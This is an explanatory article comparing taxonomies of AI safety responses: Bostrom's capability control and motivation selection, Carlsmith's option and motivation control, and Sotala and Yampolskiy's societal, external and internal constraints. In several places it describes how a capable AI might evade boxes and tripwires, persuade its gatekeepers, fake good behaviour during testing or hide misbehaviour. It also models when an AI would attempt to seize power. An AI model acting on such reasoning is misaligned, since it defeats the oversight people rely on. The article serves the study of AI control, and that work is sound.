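# Rival taxonomies of responses to catastrophic AI risk

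## What is the split between limiting an AI's capabilities and choosing its motives?

Taxonomies of responses to catastrophic AI risk sort the technical methods, company practices and laws that people propose or use to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm on a vast scale. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided methods of controlling a very capable AI into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. Other taxonomies divide responses differently, and some have a separate category for societal responses. Bostrom's classic division is a convenient baseline for comparing them.

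A catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who proposed one of the rival schemes, put the threshold at ten million deaths. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could never recover. A war that killed fifty million people but left civilisation able to rebuild would be catastrophic without being existential. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can do. Superintelligence, Bostrom's subject, far outperforms people in virtually every field.

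### The control problem

In chapter 9, Bostrom sets out his problem as a principal-agent problem, a concept from economics. One party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent), who has different interests and knows things the principal does not. In a summary of the chapter on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal scholar John Danaher gives the example of a buyer who hires someone to find a house. The agent wants the fee, will never live in the house, and can lie about how many houses he visited.

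Building a superintelligence raises two principal-agent problems. The first is getting the engineers to do what the project's sponsors want, which is a familiar problem with known remedies. The second, which Bostrom calls the control problem, is getting the AI to do what the engineers want, even after it has become more capable than they are.

Good behaviour during testing is weak evidence that an AI has good goals, since an AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well for as long as people can still switch it off. Limits on an AI's capabilities also have to be in place early, because a superintelligent AI may hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could impose a limit on it.

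Harm of this sort requires both an ability to cause it and a disposition to use that ability. Removing either should prevent the harm, which is why there are two kinds of solution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, describes loss of control in a similar way, as requiring a system to have both the relevant capabilities and a propensity to use them against human intentions.

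### Four ways to limit what an AI can do

**Boxing** confines the AI so that it can affect the world only through a narrow, pre-approved channel. *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) reprints the book's short definition of boxing, which covers both physical and informational containment. For example, a computer with no network connection might be allowed to answer typed questions only with "yes" or "no". Physical boxes can leak in ways that builders overlook. An AI might generate radio waves by moving electrons in its processor, so the box would need a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks such signals. Informational boxes rely on a human gatekeeper, whom a clever AI might persuade to give way. Each added restriction also makes the AI less useful.

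**Incentive methods** place the AI in surroundings where cooperating serves its goals. It might live among other AIs of similar power that would punish a defector, much as neighbours and courts restrain people. In Bostrom's most detailed version, the AI's keepers hand over reward tokens one at a time. These are secret strings of numbers that the AI values above all else. The first token gives the AI 99% of its maximum utility (its measure of how good an outcome is), the second gives it 99% of the remainder, and so on. Suppose misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating less than 1%. The extra percentage point of risk lowers the AI's expected utility by about 0.0099 of the maximum, while all the later tokens together are worth only 0.01. A long-term plot to secure those later tokens is therefore worthwhile only if cooperating would leave the AI almost no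 chance of getting them.

The calculation behind offering an AI rewards for cooperation is sound, but it depends on the AI trusting the people who promise them. Bostrom points out that the AI might fear that these people will be unable to deliver, lose power or simply make a mistake, and take dangerous precautions. They may also be unable to tell whether the AI's work deserves a reward. A stranger variant, anthropic capture, works only if the AI suspects that it lives in a simulation and behaves as it thinks the simulators would like.

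**Stunting** weakens the AI, for instance by running it on slow hardware or giving it data only about peptide chemistry. The right amount is hard to judge, because too much stunting reduces the AI to ordinary software and too little may let it overcome the handicap. Restricting data may also fail, because a strong reasoner might infer a great deal about the outside world from a narrow set of facts.

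**Tripwires** are tests and detectors that trigger a shutdown. They can monitor the AI's behaviour (an attempt to send a radio signal), its ability (a sudden jump in some skill) or the contents of its processing (a change in how it represents its goals). *Superintelligence 13*, notes from an online reading group on the book, adds the "honey pot", a temptation meant to expose an AI as untrustworthy if it gives in. Bostrom thinks tripwires are useful during development, though an advanced AI might evade them, and developers tired of repeated shutdowns might ignore them.

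### Four ways to shape what an AI wants

With **direct specification**, the designers write down the motives they want, as rules or as a goal to maximise. The standard example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Danaher's blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) imagines a superintelligent robot that obeys this law by putting everyone into an artificial coma. Defining "harm" more carefully would rule out comas, but probably not the next unwelcome reading. How far such examples generalise is open to dispute. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading group, observes that the examples show only that a few people failed to write a watertight specification after thinking briefly, and asks what a thousand researchers might manage in a decade.

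**Domesticity** means designing an AI to want to act only on a small scale and in a narrow setting. The usual example is an oracle, an AI whose only goal is to answer questions correctly. Bostrom hopes that specifying good behaviour is easier for one situation than for the whole world. But an oracle might seize enormous computing resources to check its answers. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper on oracles, concludes that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

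**Indirect normativity** replaces the list of values with a procedure for finding them. The designers might tell the AI to do what they would have wanted it to do if they had thought about the matter long and hard. This leaves much of the intellectual work to the AI, but a small error in the procedure could have very large effects.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks Bostrom overstates the difficulty of the problem. In a review that *Superintelligence 20* quotes at length, he argues that an AI able to manipulate people would need to understand their morality well. One could then instruct it to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. The people must be dead so that the AI cannot change their minds. This is a fair reply to the worry that a machine could never represent ethics. It is a weaker reply to the control problem, because a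 confidence trickster also understands what his victims consider right. Davis says it is hard to see the technical difficulty in getting from understanding to obedience, but Bostrom doubts that step.

**Augmentation** starts with a mind that already has decent motives and makes it more intelligent. That mind would be a human brain or a detailed computer copy of one. The process could magnify the original's flaws or corrupt a good character. Developers may also have little choice about whether to use augmentation, because it is available if superintelligence arrives through enhanced brains but not if it arrives through software built from scratch.

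### Why capability control is temporary

Bostrom regards capability control as a short-term measure and holds that people will eventually have to select an AI's motives. The main reason is that a box or a tripwire stops the escapes its builders thought of, but a superintelligence, being more capable than its builders, is likely to find ways of acting on the world that they didn't foresee. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, bases the need for motivation selection on this premise.

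Another reason is that other developers may be less careful. *Superintelligence 13* points out that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay a superintelligence, so a contained AI could fall behind an unconstrained one as soon as another developer took less care. The notes also raise the possibility that this is too pessimistic, because a contained AI might be almost as useful as one that shared its makers' goals, or useful enough to help them reach a safer position.

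Capability control can protect the time available for instilling human values in an AI. A young AI may be too simple to represent those values, and a superintelligent one may resist having its values changed, which leaves the period in between for instilling them.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) offers what looks like a much stronger argument, a mathematical proof. Suppose a procedure could tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program T, we can write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes. The procedure could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing showed no general procedure can do.

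The proof is sound, but it establishes less about boxes than the paper's title suggests. By the paper's definition, a machine is containable only if the control blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. A crude box that blocks nearly everything does not meet that definition but may still be safe, though it makes the AI less useful, as Bostrom had already noted. Engineers can also verify restricted kinds of program. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that an AI fit to work on epidemics or poverty could not stay within those restrictions, which is plausible but not part of the proof. The result does not favour motivation selection either, because the same mathematics rules out a general test for whether a program will always act on good motives.

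Bostrom ends the chapter by asking which combination of methods suits the situation. Some methods work well together. For example, an AI that is confined to a box and has no wish to leave it is safer than one that is only confined.

### How to judge a scheme

Every taxonomy needs a dividing principle, the question that decides where each item goes. Road safety measures, for example, can be sorted by what they act on (driver, vehicle or road) or by when they work (before, during or after a crash). Driving lessons, airbags and crash barriers fit easily into the first scheme. An ambulance service doesn't fit there, but it clearly belongs under "after" in the second. Speed limits are hard to place in the second scheme because they prevent some crashes and make others less severe.

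A classification scheme can leave gaps, and its categories can overlap. How much either flaw matters depends on what the scheme is for. A ministry that wants to give each measure to exactly one department needs categories that do not overlap. A researcher looking for neglected problems can accept overlap but not gaps, since anything without a category is easy to forget. Overlap is also acceptable if the scheme allows an item to have several labels, so that a speed limit can be filed under both "before" and "during".

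The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Motivation selection method* clearly divides methods that influence what an AI wants from methods that restrict what it can do. The lines between the eight individual methods are less clear. Danaher notes that limiting an AI's data, a form of stunting, overlaps with informational boxing. A commenter on *Superintelligence 14* tries to show that the four motivation methods exclude one another. In his reconstruction, designers select motives directly, select them indirectly, adopt existing motives they believe friendly (augmentation), or adopt motives they do not believe friendly and constrain them (domesticity). His account of domesticity does not match the book's definition, in which designers create the limited motives themselves.

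Some proposals fit both categories. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes a deliberately weak inner enclosure that any AI approaching dangerous ability could break out of, which would quickly lead to its shutdown. The paper treats capability control and motivation selection as distinct approaches, but presents its proposal as combining elements of both. There is dispute over whether the two categories are separate and whether they cover every solution.

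The split covers only solutions to the control problem, in which well-meaning developers try to keep their own AI from acting against them. Bostrom sets aside the sponsors' trouble with their engineers as a more ordinary matter. He discusses policy elsewhere in the book, including the principle that societies should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also considers people who might deliberately direct an AI to undermine human control, a danger that does not arise from a developer's failure to control its own system. Because the eight methods are ways to control an AI, they do not include a licensing law for AI companies. That omission is a gap only if someone uses the list as an inventory of everything that could lower the risk.

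## Does the two-way split cover everything, and are its halves separate?

In *Superintelligence 13*, a 2014 thread from the LessWrong reading group, one commenter argued that, for agents, the control problem has no solutions besides capability control and motivation selection. An agent does something because it has a goal and has worked out that the action will achieve it. Changing what the agent does therefore requires changing either its goal, which is motivation selection, or how it works things out, which the commenter counted as capability control.

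Unlike Bostrom's definition, this one does not require capability control to limit anything. The commenter noted that capability control could include making an AI more capable, perhaps so that it realises that doing what people hope for is a good idea.

The argument also applies only to agents. Developers could instead build a system that has strong cognitive abilities but is not like an agent, such as a program that predicts protein shapes and pursues no goals. The commenter thought the book implicitly assumed that smart things are agents, and suggested that building such a system might therefore count as capability control. That stretches the category, because nobody has restricted an agent.

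### The exception for incentives

Another comment in the thread pointed out that one can also leave the agent's goal alone and change the world so that different actions achieve it. This is how incentives work. A commuter who wants the cheapest journey will switch from car to train if the train becomes cheaper than driving, although neither her goal nor her ability to compare prices has changed.

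Taken literally, the completeness argument leaves out boxing and tripwires as well as incentives, so the exception is wider than the comment suggests. Boxing an AI by unplugging its network cable, or installing a tripwire, changes which of its actions will work but not its goal or its reasoning. Of Bostrom's four capability control methods, only stunting changes how well the AI itself can think.

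The phrase "what an AI can do" causes the trouble because it may refer to the AI's skills or to its opportunities. A locked door takes away a burglar's opportunity but not his skill. If capability control covers both skills and opportunities, it includes boxing and tripwires.

Incentives still do not fit. The EA Forum's *Capability control method*, a short reference entry, follows Bostrom in listing incentive methods among the restrictions on what an AI can do. But offering an AI a larger reward for cooperating gives it a better reason to cooperate without restricting what it can do.

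Another participant proposed fear as a third category because goals attract an agent, while fears and prohibitions repel it. These are different kinds of motive, but the difference does not require another category, since designers who make an AI averse to lying have shaped what it wants.

### A worked example

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI can either comply with its developers or try to seize power. It values compliance at 5, a successful seizure at 10 and a failed one at 0, and it estimates its chance of success at 0.6. An attempt is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 to the AI, which is more than 5, so it tries to seize power.

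Let C be the value of compliance, S the value of success, F the value of failure and p the AI's estimate of its chance of success. The AI complies when C is greater than pS + (1 − p)F. The table shows what happens when developers introduce one safeguard at a time.

| Safeguard | Value of complying | Value of attempting seizure | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Attempt |
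| Boxing cuts the chance of success to 0.4 | 5 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | Comply |
| A better reward raises the value of compliance to 7 | 7 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Comply |
| A changed motive cuts the value of success to 7 | 5 | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 | Comply |
| A tripwire the AI does not know of | 5 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Attempt |

The tripwire doesn't change the AI's choice to make an attempt, because the AI still believes its chance of success is 0.6. If the tripwire stops nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the true chance is 0.06 and the AI will almost always fail. If the AI learned about the tripwire, it would value an attempt at only 0.6 and would comply.

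The secret tripwire shows another gap in the completeness argument, which covers only ways of changing what an agent does. A safeguard can also prevent harm without changing the agent's behavior, as a sprinkler system can save a building after an arsonist sets it on fire.

The reward works only if the AI would lose it by attempting a seizure. If the AI received the extra 2 points whatever it did, compliance would be worth 7, a successful attempt 12 and a failed attempt 2. An attempt would then be worth 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8 on average, so the AI would still prefer it to compliance by one point.

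Small changes of different kinds can also work in combination. Cutting the chance of success to 0.55 leaves an attempt worth 5.5, and cutting the value of success to 9 leaves it worth 5.4. Neither change alone is enough to make the AI comply, but with both, an attempt is worth only 4.95 and the AI complies.

The model leaves out many sources of harm. If a second developer builds a similar AI with no safeguards, nothing the first developer does to its own AI will change the second AI's choice. If the user is malicious, complying may itself be the harmful option, as when an AI helps a criminal design a weapon. Errors don't involve this choice, since an AI that misreads a medical record may give dangerous advice while trying to help.

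A political scientist in the reading group made a related complaint that too many participants talked about what "we" should do, whereas politics always includes "them". States can hire technical talent for hostile purposes, and even the security agencies of a single country compete and keep secrets from one another. Bostrom's list covers only the control problem and was not meant to answer this complaint.

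### Where the halves run together

Numbers alone are not always enough to tell the two halves apart. In the example, boxing changes a probability and a new motive changes a value. But the value of compliance could rise from 5 to 7 either because the developers pay the AI more or because they have made it like compliance more, and the AI's choice would be the same. The distinction depends on what people have changed, which matters in practice because a developer can check what it has paid far more easily than what an AI wants.

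Some proposals could belong to either half of the split, depending on details that their descriptions leave out. A commenter in the 2014 thread suggested programming an AI to halt and await instructions once it was 99.95% sure that it had improved its objective by at least 1%. Another participant saw two ways to read this. If the AI's goal is still to improve the objective as far as possible, the halt is an obstacle that a powerful AI would probably find a way around. If its goal is only the 1% improvement, halting doesn't conflict with that goal. The halt is capability control on the first reading and motivation selection on the second, and only the second removes the AI's reason to resist.

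Other proposals limit abilities partly by acting on motives. *Superintelligence 13* describes an elaborate stunting scheme in which an AI would learn to associate forbidden subjects, such as programming and weapons, with fear and the expectation of punishment, so that it would avoid acquiring dangerous skills.

Capability is also hard to measure without reference to motives. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision theory to examine the claim that capable AIs should be expected to seek power because it is useful for a wide range of final goals. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim but thinks it may have limited predictive use, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals.

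This matters for capability control because developers often exchange one kind of access for another. Suppose a company takes away an AI's access to a chemistry laboratory and gives it a bank account. Whether the AI is less powerful depends on whether it wanted to make a poison or hire people. Only taking away the laboratory is easier to assess because, in a choice like the one in the example, removing an option cannot improve the best result available to the AI, whatever its goals. Some restrictions therefore make sense without knowing the AI's motives. But an AI needs some access to be useful, and deciding which access to allow usually requires a view about what it might want.

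### Carlsmith's motivation control and option control

One remedy is to treat the AI's surroundings as a separate item. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished an AI's internal objectives and capabilities from its external circumstances, which include the options and incentives it faces. He later rearranged these into two broad approaches, trying to shape an AI's motives (motivation control) or its available options (option control).

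An AI's options depend on both its capabilities and its environment. A skilled hacker with no computer cannot break into a bank's systems, and neither can an unskilled person with an excellent computer. Option control therefore includes both narrow capability control, such as removing dangerous knowledge from an AI, and changes to the environment, such as better computer security.

Carlsmith's account of going rogue in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* closely resembles the comparison in the worked example. Going rogue means, roughly, seeking power in ways people would not accept, and an AI does this when it prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option. Its assessment of the rogue option depends on the paths to success and their chances, how much it wants the power (ambition), how much it dislikes the means (inhibition) and how much it dislikes the consequences of failing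 (failure aversion). Its assessment of the non-rogue option depends on what it can expect if it behaves and how satisfied it is with that.

Option control holds the AI's motives fixed and changes its options. Developers can restrict rogue options by removing them or making them less likely to succeed. Boxing and the secret tripwire both belong here, since a safeguard can make a rogue option less likely to succeed whether or not the AI knows about it. Developers can also reward cooperation by improving the best non-rogue option. Incentives therefore have their own category and don't have to be classified as restrictions.

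In principle, developers could also threaten an AI with punishment for a failed attempt. In the worked example, lowering the value of failure from 0 to −3 would reduce the value of an attempt to 4.8 and make the AI comply. Carlsmith counts such deterrence as option control but advises great caution, because AIs' interests might matter morally and because he regards conflicts in which powerful agents carry out threats against one another as basically the worst way the future could go wrong.

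Rewards have other difficulties besides the problem of trust that Bostrom raised. Developers may not know what an AI wants, and a very powerful AI might be able to get more of it by taking control. Carlsmith argues that even legal protections an AI keeps however it behaves can give it a reason to cooperate, because the legal order that provides them would probably not survive a successful takeover. Developers can also make rewards conditional, for example on an AI reporting another AI's misconduct with evidence they can check.

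Motivation control, by contrast, holds the options fixed and changes how the AI evaluates them. In a companion essay, Carlsmith breaks the task into four steps:

1. Make the AI follow instructions in situations where testing is safe.
2. Prevent it from faking good behaviour in ways that corrupt the evidence.
3. Make sure it also follows instructions when it has a real chance of going rogue.
4. Write instructions that rule out rogue behaviour.

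Carlsmith regards the first three as deep challenges and the fourth as perhaps comparatively straightforward. The central difficulty is that nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to take over the world. Developers must infer from safe situations how it will behave in dangerous ones, and a large enough mistake would leave them no chance to try again. People do make such inferences about each other. For example, Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him, although the friend has never had the chance. But an advanced AI may be much harder to understand than a friend, and it may be trying to mislead its testers.

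### Three questions about any safeguard

In posts from 2024, Carlsmith added three questions for anyone who relies on motives, options or both: which incentives the developers want the AI to have, why those incentives would keep people safe, and how the developers will create them. He says his newer series almost entirely supersedes those posts.

Developers who box an AI might require nothing of its motives, only that it be unable to take over. This would be safe because an AI that cannot take over will not, but it is much harder to achieve than to explain. Developers might test the AI in a mock environment and conclude that, because it could not take over there, it cannot take over anywhere. The whole case for safety would then depend on that inference.

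Carlsmith's other example, which he admits is somewhat silly, is an AI with an extremely strong inhibition against lying. Before letting it do anything, its developers ask whether it is trying to take over, and they shut it down if it says yes. The plan depends on both motive and procedure, because it works only if the developers ask and the AI's aversion to lying outweighs its wish to avoid being shut down.

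These questions add to the classification, because calling a safeguard "option control" describes where it acts but not whether it will work. Carlsmith himself was unsure how useful the framework would be. The question of which incentives to want reappears in his newer account as the fourth step of motivation control, where developers must decide what their instructions should rule out.

### How each half depends on the other

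Carlsmith's first recommendation is to pursue both kinds of control as far as possible. Ideally, an AI would behave well even if it had a high chance of taking over, and the safeguards would hold even if its motives were as bad as they could be. This is a demanding standard. In the worked example, an AI that values success at 7 complies only while its chance of success is below about 0.71. If success were certain, it would comply only if it valued success at less than 5. If it valued success at 1,000, its chance of success would have to be below 0.005.

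Each half can also make the other easier or harder to achieve. Carlsmith observes that as an AI becomes more capable, more situations give it dangerous options, so developers have fewer situations in which they can safely test its motives. Stronger option control can slow the loss of these safe testing situations. For instance, an AI with exceptional hacking skills might be safe to study only on an exceptionally secure computer system.

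In the other direction, robust option control over a superintelligence probably requires help from AIs with trustworthy motives. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence might find strategies that people did not foresee. It might also use strategies that people could not recognise even while they were happening. Blocking those would take superhuman work, either to watch the AI or to secure its surroundings. Developers might get that work from weaker AIs they trust. Relying on AIs they don't trust would be much more dangerous, because those AIs might cooperate with the one they were supposed to restrain.

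Carlsmith therefore thinks option control is most promising for early AIs that are not yet superintelligent. Their work could help researchers develop a mature science of motivation control, which he thinks people will probably need by the time they build a full superintelligence. This is close to Bostrom's view that limits on capability are temporary, but Carlsmith gives the early period a larger role, since weaker AIs would do much of the research needed for the later one. He also expects option control to remain somewhat useful for superintelligences, because even an imperfect restriction can make going rogue less attractive.

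### What the revision repairs and what it keeps

Carlsmith mainly repairs the category that Bostrom called capability control. He separates an AI's skills from its opportunities and gives rewards a proper place. His scheme also makes it natural to rely on several partial safeguards, like the two small changes that succeeded only together in the worked example.

The boundary between motives and options is still not perfectly sharp, because an AI's beliefs do not fit neatly into either category. Suppose developers bluff the AI in the example into thinking that its chance of success is 0.4. It will comply, although its motives, skills and surroundings have not changed. In 2024 Carlsmith listed an AI's model of the world as a separate component but mostly set aside attempts to interfere with it. His newer work generally assumes that advanced AIs will have accurate beliefs unless people deliberately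 aim for inaccurate ones. If so, bluffing is a poor long-term safeguard, and accurate beliefs should also help an AI to recognise a genuine offer.

The revision keeps Bostrom's basic picture of an agent that might turn against the people who built it, and treats other developers mainly as part of that agent's environment or as a source of competitive pressure. Its comparison of rogue and non-rogue options still largely leaves out malicious users and honest mistakes.

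The environment covers some measures that Bostrom's list of eight methods omits. Because it includes both the AI's immediate surroundings and the rest of the world, Carlsmith can count better international coordination against rogue AIs as option control. This makes the category broad enough to include both a laboratory's passwords and a country's foreign policy. Carlsmith acknowledges this breadth, but a government deciding which ministry should do what would need finer divisions.

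Even a category this broad does not naturally include building AI more slowly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, another essay in Carlsmith's series, starts from the premise that in some realistic scenarios humanity will be killed or disempowered unless people significantly restrain AI development to give alignment research more time. Such restraint acts on developers' choices and can begin before there is any dangerous AI whose motives or options need controlling.

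## What changes when society becomes a category of its own?

Bostrom's split has no place for laws, but *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey published a few months after his book, puts laws, treaties and public institutions in their own category. It sorts proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI) into societal proposals, external constraints and internal constraints. Societal proposals are actions for society to take, such as regulating research. External constraints restrict an AGI from outside to limit the damage it can do. Internal constraints are features of an AGI's own design that make it act safely or make it easier to control.

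The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a first version of the survey as a technical report in 2013, before Bostrom's book came out, so the survey isn't a reply to Bostrom, though it looks like one. In a footnote to the journal article, which appeared online in December 2014, the two authors explain that they had already written the paper when the book came out and had no time to take proper account of it.

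They look beyond design because making only some AGIs safe is not enough, a point they think people often forget. A proposal also needs a way to ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do considerable harm. Suppose twenty teams each build an AGI, and each has a 95% chance of making its own safe. If those chances are independent, the probability that all twenty are safe is about 36%. Better engineering would raise the 95%, but it wouldn't address the risk from a team that didn't use it.

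### The whole tree

The table shows the main groups in the scheme, with an example of each and the authors' opinion of it.

| Branch | Group | Example | The authors' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Do nothing | Wait, because AGI is far off | Requires unjustified confidence |
| Societal | Integrate AGIs into society | Property law that binds people and AGIs alike | Works only if safe AGIs enforce it |
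| Societal | Regulate research | Boards that review risky projects | Worth supporting, though the best method is unclear |
| Societal | Enhance humans | Copy human minds into computers | Might buy time |
| Societal | Relinquish the technology | Ban AGI or powerful chips | Not viable |
| External | Confinement | A sealed virtual world | A useful first line of defence |
| External | Enforcement by other AGIs | AGIs that police one another | Really a variant of internal constraints |
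| Internal | Oracle AI | A system that only answers questions | A stepping stone |
| Internal | Top-down designs | An AGI that learns what people value | Value learning deserves high priority |
| Internal | Bottom-up and hybrid designs | An AGI with a human-like mind | Some promise if human-like, otherwise little |
| Internal | AGI Nanny | A temporary guardian that blocks more advanced AGIs | Promising, but perhaps unworkable |
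| Internal | Formal verification | Proof that a change leaves an AGI's goals intact | Very hard, but worth attempting |
| Internal | Motivational weaknesses | Indifference to being shut down | Useful, but not enough alone |

The scheme first separates societal proposals from "AGI design proposals", then divides the design proposals into external and internal constraints. Only the second division is an alternative to Bostrom's.

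### What society might do

Sotala and Yampolskiy include doing nothing in their list of responses because they were mapping a debate in which some people thought no action was needed. They argue that ignoring the risk completely requires confidence that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major danger, that nobody can do much useful work yet, or that it would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity. They compare the case with asteroid impacts, which people consider worth studying even though one civilisation-threatening impact every 100,000 years implies a risk of just under 0.1% per century.

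The case for integration is stronger. The economist Robin Hanson hopes for a legal order that both people and AGIs would have an interest in upholding. If AGIs respected property, people would have less need to care what AGIs wanted. Young people could in principle band together and take pensioners' savings, but they don't. The survey's reply is an analogy with British working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to under two million in 1924 as engines replaced them. The horses could always have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. A sufficiently clever AGI could also ruin people legally by talking them into repeated bad trades.

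Somebody would therefore have to police the AGIs. People and narrow AI (AI that handles only particular tasks) could not do this for long, so the police would have to be AGIs with acceptable values. Integration can begin only after an internal constraint has succeeded. It also requires the power of AGIs to grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

Regulation faces practical obstacles. There is no clear line between narrow AI and AGI, so legislators would struggle to define what they were forbidding. One country outside a treaty might cause a catastrophe, and restraint in some countries could encourage others to hurry. An AGI project is probably easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, although advanced research tends to need investments large enough for inspectors to notice. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite James Miller's suggestion that a country losing the race might even launch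 a nuclear first strike. They still support regulation, because many technologies have come under international rules and an arms race would be among the worst possible outcomes. These are good reasons to try to regulate, but they don't help much in deciding which regulation to choose.

They are much more critical of relinquishment, since nobody has ever permanently given up a technology with so many uses. The environmentalist Bill McKibben cited as precedents Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s and China giving up seafaring in the 1400s. Neither change was permanent, since Japan fought with firearms in the Second World War and China now has a navy. Anthony Berglas, who had proposed outlawing more powerful computer hardware, later told the authors that he no longer believed this could work.

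### Outside the machine and inside it

Confinement is what Bostrom calls boxing, with a few additions. One is to ask only "safe questions", which a person could have answered without a superintelligence. A researcher with two possible cancer treatments might ask which to test first, and the AGI would merely save time. The paper also recommends cheap, ready-made confinement software. A team that built an AGI unexpectedly might have spent nothing on security, and its AGI might still be weak enough for the software to contain it. The paper warns, however, that such a team might install the software and consider its duty done.

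Enforcement proposals rely on AGIs to guard against other AGIs. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes a chain in which people check an AGI slightly more capable than themselves, that AGI checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Others imagine a community of roughly equal AGIs that restrain any member that misbehaves. Such a community might stop one bad AGI, but it offers no protection if most of its members have the same flaw. The enforcing AGIs must already have good values, which is why Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that enforcement is a way of implementing internal constraints and not an independent proposal.

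They nevertheless leave it in the external branch, though either position can be defended. The guards are an external constraint on the one AGI they watch, but the safety of the whole population of AGIs depends on how their designers made them. The right category therefore changes with the number of machines being considered. This question seldom arises for Bostrom's methods, which mostly concern a single AI.

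Among internal constraints, the paper rates value learning as closest to what people need in the end. A value learner starts without a fixed list of values and works out what people want, for instance from how they behave. This is difficult because human wants change, conflict and refer to one another. An addict, for example, may want a drug and also want not to want it. The AGI would also have to behave safely before it had finished learning. With bottom-up methods, such as rewarding an AGI for good conduct, good conduct in tests may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. A human-like AGI might pick up values as people do, but people have a long record of abusing power.

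Formal verification could support any of these designs by proving mathematically that an AGI's changes to itself would preserve its goals. But in cryptography, attackers have broken communications protocols that researchers had proved secure, because the proofs relied on assumptions that did not match how the protocols operated in practice.

### The medium term and the long term

For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favour regulation, merging people with machines, confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses. For the long term, they favour value learning, with human-like designs as a possibly easier but less reliable alternative. Confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses could help a careful team, but they would not stop a careless team or contain a sufficiently intelligent AGI.

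Bostrom treated one whole category, capability control, as temporary. The survey's medium-term list draws on all three branches, and some internal constraints are as temporary as confining an AGI in a box. We can therefore infer little about how long a safeguard will last from the fact that it is part of an AGI's design.

The long-term list consists entirely of designs, although the authors insist that safe designs are insufficient if other people build unsafe AGIs. Their answer seems to be that safe AGIs would make enforcement possible later. They call funding for safety research the primary solution, partly because it would help produce the constraints that integration depends on. On this view, society pays for the design work, and the resulting AGIs then help protect society. The plan does not cover the period when the first safe AGI exists but cannot yet restrain the others.

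### Matching Bostrom's eight methods

Bostrom's methods don't fit neatly into the survey's categories when each is matched to its nearest equivalent. If the survey simply added a societal branch to his split, capability control would correspond to external constraints and motivation selection to internal ones.

| Bostrom's method | Nearest equivalents in the survey |
|---|---|
| Boxing | Confinement (external) |
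| Incentive methods | Legal and economic controls (societal); enforcement by AGIs (external); easily satisfied goals (internal) |
| Stunting | Memory resets (external); limits on self-improvement (internal); hardware bans (societal) |
| Tripwires | Trick questions and honey pots within confinement (external) |
| Direct specification | Top-down designs based on rules or an ethical theory (internal) |
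| Domesticity | Oracle AI and some motivational weaknesses (internal) |
| Indirect normativity | Value learning (internal) |
| Augmentation | Human enhancement (societal) |

Bostrom sorts safeguards by what they change, while Sotala and Yampolskiy sort them by where they are. For example, a programmed limit on how fast an AGI improves itself is inside the machine but restricts the AGI's ability, and a law that makes cooperation profitable is outside the machine but gives the AGI a reason to cooperate.

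Motivational weaknesses show the mismatch best. These are internal constraints that, in the paper's words, "make it easier to control AGI via external constraints" without making the AGI's values safer. For example, an AGI could be made indifferent to whether explosives attached to its hardware go off. Bostrom's split would call this motivation selection, because the designers have shaped the AGI's motives. Yet the only purpose of the indifference is to keep an external safeguard working, and the AGI could still have terrible goals.

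Another version gives the AGI a high discount rate, so it cares much more about the near future than the distant one. If it halves the value of a reward for each day it must wait, a reward of a billion units in thirty days is worth slightly less than one unit today. That would discourage long-term plots. But an AGI can reach a distant goal through a series of steps that each pay off quickly, and an AGI with no interest in the distant future might damage humanity's long-term prospects.

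Easily satisfied goals work like Bostrom's reward tokens. An AGI that gets almost its maximum reward unless people suspect misbehaviour has little to gain from a revolt. Bostrom counts this kind of arrangement as capability control, while Sotala and Yampolskiy count it as internal because it depends on designing an AGI that is so easily satisfied. They also note that the AGI would have a reason to hide anything people might interpret as misbehaviour.

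### Enhanced humans

Human enhancement differs from augmentation in the role intended for the enhanced mind. In Bostrom's augmentation, that mind becomes the superintelligence, whereas enhancement in the survey is meant to let humanity keep up with AGIs that someone else has built. Sotala and Yampolskiy find uploading the most promising form of enhancement. It would transfer the information in a brain to a computer and run the mind there. Uploaded researchers might think much faster than ordinary people and so gain time to work on safety.

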